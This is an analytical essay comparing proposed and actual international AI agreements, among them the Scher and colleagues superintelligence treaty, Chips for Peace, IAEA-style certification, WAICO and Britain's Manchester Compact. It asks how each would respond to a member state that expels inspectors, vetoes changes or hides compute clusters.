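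In the most dangerous case, a government that found a way to unlock its chips could refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw, leaving the other members bound by rules it no longer had to follow. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make hardware-enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. They conclude that an agreement in which the hardware only verifies compliance would probably be more stable, because the other members could respond as soon as they detected a breach, without first unlocking their own chips.

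## How proposed AI agreements treat a member that turns hostile

If hardware only verifies compliance, governments have to enforce an agreement themselves, so it has to specify who may act against a member and how. Most proposals for AI agreements describe the limits on members in far more detail than the response to a member that ignores those limits but remains in the agreement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposed agreement, with fifteen articles. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want governments to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans until they can develop it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took, and require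 monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The United States and China would lead it together.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes starting with the United States and its democratic allies instead. Members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits with poorer countries, and keep chips away from states that refused to do the same.

Other proposals borrow from the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. Countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips. *International governance of civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, had already proposed certifying whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies.

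None of these proposals has become an official negotiating text. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported an AI agency like the IAEA in 2023, according to another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The UN later created a scientific panel and a series of talks on AI, but neither has inspectors. The export controls in O'Keefe's plan have come closest to being adopted, but today's chip controls lack the shared safety rules and benefits that the plan paired with them.

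In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. In November, Britain announced that it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

### What the texts provide

An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would presumably copy many of its rules, so the table lists those rules alongside the two most detailed proposals.

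| | Scher and colleagues | O'Keefe | IAEA pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The United States and China must agree | Members negotiate standards, with no stated voting rule | A board, mostly by simple majority |
| Updating limits | A technical body proposes changes, and either government can veto them | Each member writes the standards into its own law | A separate treaty sets the limits |
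| Inspection | Constant monitoring of declared sites, and surprise visits if both governments agree | Visits by a central body, and reviews by other members | Regular visits, and the board can ask for more access |
| Information | The United States and China receive everything | No stated rule | Inspectors keep secrets but report breaches |
| Suspension | None | Expulsion, with no stated procedure | Two-thirds of votes cast, if the board recommends it |
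| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up its large clusters | No stated rule | Three months' notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Response to a breach | Any member may act, in the last resort by force | Loss of chips and software | Loss of aid, and referral to the Security Council |

The IAEA pattern would be awkward for limits on AI training. Scher and colleagues note that governments have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lasted anyway because the materials for a bomb don't change much. But they estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. If nobody updated a limit for three years, it would allow capabilities that had required 27 times the permitted computing power when the limit was set.

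The proposed agreement also has conflicting rules on information. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, but it must also protect the identity of whistleblowers. If an American or Chinese engineer reported a secret project at home and the first rule took precedence, the report would go to the government running the project.

### One member sends the inspectors home

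Suppose a member has large data centres and makes a part that every advanced chip factory needs. It expels the inspectors and votes against every change to the limits, but stays in the agreement.

Under the superintelligence agreement, most states would be badly placed to try this, because at first only the United States and China would have seats on the Executive Council. If any member complained, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the state would have to grant access within 24 hours. Within about a week, the state would have to back down or openly defy both superpowers, which could order it to give up chips and call for sanctions. The state could still stall for a while, because it must approve the inspection team.

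The council decides by consensus, so if the hostile member is the United States or China, it could block the inspection, the finding of a violation and the call for sanctions. Adding members to the council wouldn't help, because each new one would also get a veto.

Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its default is the opposite of theirs. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. An AI agreement could copy this rule only if its council had more than two members.

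Updates to the limits would mostly stop as well. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, clusters and research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The text doesn't forbid reissuing the same change every month. But the head serves a four-year term, and both governments must consent to a successor. A hostile government could withhold consent and leave the post empty. It could also refuse to agree on a budget, as Russia did for years in the OSCE.

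A council seat also gives a member power over other members' trade, because every transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the council's consensus, even between two members in good standing. A hostile China could therefore hold up a Dutch machine bound for South Korea. But the United States could also block every machine bound for China. This rule is close to CoCom's old rule for sales, and it makes denying new equipment to a hostile member easy, provided the other side can bear the retaliation.

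Even if the council is deadlocked, any member may take "Protective Actions" without a vote when there is "credible evidence" that a state is trying to develop superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members should try measures such as sanctions first. A member that acts must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

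It isn't clear that expelling inspectors would be enough to justify action against a member. The agreement presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, but expelling inspectors doesn't prove that such a training run is taking place. Each government would have to judge that for itself. The council reviews every action afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against its own attack.

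The stated justification for the clause is that states would use force against such a threat anyway, and that written conditions make the deterrent clearer and misuse harder. This is a fair point about a small state with one secret data centre, but against a nuclear power the threat of force is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. Short of force, the agreement offers little except sanctions that each government imposes on its own.

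### Expulsion from a club

Under Chips for Peace, the same member would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and AI software. O'Keefe doesn't say who would vote on this, by what majority or how soon. He suggests the framework might at first resemble CoCom, but if it adopted CoCom's unanimity rule for membership decisions, the member could veto its own expulsion. Another of his models, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, offers more hope because it suspended Russia in February 2023.

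In a loose club, the other members wouldn't have to wait for an expulsion, because each government could stop its own exports. National rules can take effect quickly. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips did so four days after its announcement. The hostile member also couldn't stop the others from tightening their safety rules, since each member writes the common standards into its own law. On both points, a loose club would do better than the superintelligence agreement with its two vetoes.

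Its leverage over a hostile member is less certain. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. That gives them ample leverage over an outsider, but a hostile member is itself one of the suppliers. Cutting off a supplier such as the Netherlands or the United States would also hurt the members that did it. O'Keefe recommends procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, but he doesn't describe any.

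He recognises that a defector might keep what the others had shared with it, such as chips or trained models. Renting members computing power in someone else's data centre would be safer than giving them hardware, though poorer members might find renting much less attractive.

### A certificate that can lapse

An agency with a board like the IAEA's could find a hostile member in breach by majority vote. But if it relied on the Security Council to act on that finding, as the IAEA did over North Korea, each of the Council's five permanent members could veto any common penalty.

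Certification could remove the need to ask the Security Council for a penalty if exporters stopped selling chips to any country without a certificate. Nuclear suppliers already use a similar test when they ask whether a buyer has accepted full safeguards.

The founders would have to decide whether a certificate stays valid until members vote to withdraw it or lapses every year unless they vote to renew it. Under the first rule, a hostile member would need only enough allies to block a withdrawal, whereas under the second it would need enough to win the renewal vote. The second rule works like snapback and is much safer, but it also gives the other members more scope to punish a member for something unrelated to AI.

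Even a good certification rule works only if exporters follow it. Russia and China each found exceptions in the nuclear rules for a favoured customer, and a chip supplier could do the same. The rule would also leave existing data centres running, and it wouldn't oblige the uncertified state to keep selling the part that everyone else needs.

### The official plans of 2026

WAICO had grown to 37 members by the time SESEC published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a summary for European standards bodies. The members include Russia, Belarus and Iran, as well as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's three priorities are to build members' AI skills, match suppliers with users and support the UN's work on AI.

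None of these priorities involves capping computing power or inspecting data centres, so the member in the scenario would have no inspectors to expel. It could still lose access to joint projects and Chinese technology, which might matter to a poor country but hardly to one with large data centres of its own.

According to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, WAICO's members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are not members. China is the only member that holds a major chokepoint in the chip supply chain, so WAICO's current members couldn't deny chips to anyone without outside help.

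The Manchester Compact is at a much earlier stage. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can see when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the wrong hands. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement does not set out a voting rule, a right to inspect another country's data centres or a response to a breach.

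The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and it agrees its joint statements by consensus, so a hostile member could weaken the compact before anyone signed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister presents Britain as an honest broker. But the Greek news site Enikos (2026), relaying a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that has to overcome American reservations. Unlike an honest broker, which needs every major power to agree, such a coalition can go ahead without the ones that refuse.

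It would be unreasonable to expect an expulsion clause in a first announcement. But the longer the founders wait to add one, the more they risk needing a hostile member's consent, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Why a hostile member would stay

The superintelligence agreement has the strictest terms for states that leave. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its large clusters and chipmaking equipment to sites the council controls or make them permanently unusable. Otherwise it risks Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues designed these terms with North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind.

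A state that withdrew would have to give up its chips, so one that wanted to keep them would do better to stay in and refuse the inspectors. The agreement would still require it to switch off hardware that nobody could verify, but if it sat on the council, it could veto the technical body's finding. The founders could close this gap by treating a long refusal of access, perhaps thirty days, as a withdrawal, so that the duty to give up chips would apply without a vote.

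Another proposal in the paper is to keep important data centres in third countries, where the host could confiscate them if their owner left the agreement. This would be a strong safeguard against the member in the scenario, but it would give the host control of a new chokepoint, and the host could also turn hostile.

### How quickly the others would notice

The other members would know about the refusal the same day, but they would need longer to learn what the state was doing with its declared data centres or whether it had hidden ones.

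Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could locate large data centres within days or weeks. Smaller ones are harder. The authors calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations, if they used 8-bit arithmetic and ran at half their peak speed. The same assumptions give these times for larger clusters:

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to reach the limit | Time to repeat the Grok 4 training run |
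|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Finding anything smaller may be quite difficult | 4 months | 160 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 2 months |

A state could use a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips to exceed the agreement's limit before anyone noticed, but the cluster would be too small for a training run on the scale of 2025's largest. Matching one of those runs within two years would take about 8,000 chips or more, which is close to the size of cluster that intelligence services could probably find. This is fairly encouraging for an agreement with a high limit, but much less so for one with a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

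Better algorithms would shrink these times. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds each year, after three years 10,000 chips could train a model to match Grok 4 in about three weeks, and 1,000 chips could do it in seven months. The agreement therefore restricts research on algorithms too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track many of them. They admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven.

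Tracking researchers also works less well if AI does the research. In 2025 the authors thought that running existing models wouldn't do much to advance AI, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In November 2026 the British prime minister warned that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If that happens, a member could use its chips to run an existing model, which is permitted, and have the model look for better algorithms.

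Once the inspectors had left, satellites and power records could show that a data centre was busy, but not what it was computing. The rule that unverifiable hardware must be switched off would help, because the other members would only have to establish whether the building was drawing power. That is far easier than telling training from ordinary use.

Governments responded to both North Korea and Iran years after they first noticed a problem. A member with large data centres could do a great deal in that time, so detecting hostility faster would help little unless governments also decided faster how to respond.

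### Rivals inside from the start, or a club first

Governments disagree about whether to admit rivals from the start or build a group of like-minded states first. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes one extreme as a "strategy of control", which tries to keep the most advanced AI technology within a small club of American allies. Guterres took the opposite view at the founding of WAICO, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

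The best argument for including rivals is that a limit on AI fails if it leaves out a capable developer. Scher and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need only a couple of years to catch up. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, likewise thinks Britain's guardrails need the support of both the United States and China.

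There is some historical support for including rivals in an agreement. The nuclear export guidelines of the 1970s showed that enemies can agree on a limit when both fear the same thing. A member that turns hostile also remains bound by its duties, as Syria did under the chemical weapons treaty, though it may ignore them. A group made up only of allies could refuse to sell machines to China, but it would have no right to inspect a Chinese data centre.

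Supporters of a club can answer that its members have leverage now and would lose some of it by admitting a rival too early. The members can offer chips to states that follow safety rules, and stop supplying a state that breaks them. A rival that joins first and turns hostile later would keep its chips and its vote, as Russia kept its vote in Wassenaar. The Australia Group and the coalition of 2022 avoided this problem because Russia belonged to neither.

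But the governments in those groups wanted to deny goods to someone else, so they didn't need Russia to restrict itself. A ceiling on training would have to bind China, which already has large data centres and makes some of its own chips. A club is therefore the better design for controlling the supply of chips, but it can't replace a worldwide limit on how states use them.

Supporters of WAICO claim it offers a more inclusive alternative. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts WAICO's openness with American export controls and exclusive blocs. WAICO hasn't brought the United States and China into the same agreement, which is the hard part of the inclusive plan, though it may well give poorer countries a voice they lack elsewhere.

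Rivals could also accept inspections and limits without getting a veto over enforcement, roughly as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and China would probably resist the same terms for AI, but they might accept a narrower version that let each veto new limits, though not an inspection or a finding that it had broken existing ones.

Both camps would proceed by stages. O'Keefe would begin with strong duties for a few allies, then open membership to most states willing to accept them. Scher and colleagues outline a possible path that begins with weak duties for the two main rivals, the United States and China. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems, and monitoring and limits would come later. A government that turned hostile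 early on this path would gain little, because it would not yet have other members' secrets or a veto over their trade.

O'Keefe leaves open whether the club should admit states that aren't democracies. He also points out that China is trying to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on the United States or its allies. If China succeeds, the allies will have much less to offer in return for inspections, so they would have to negotiate while China still wants their machines. They could insist that inspections work for a few years before China gets a vote in the club, instead of accepting a promise, as Wassenaar's founders did with Russia.
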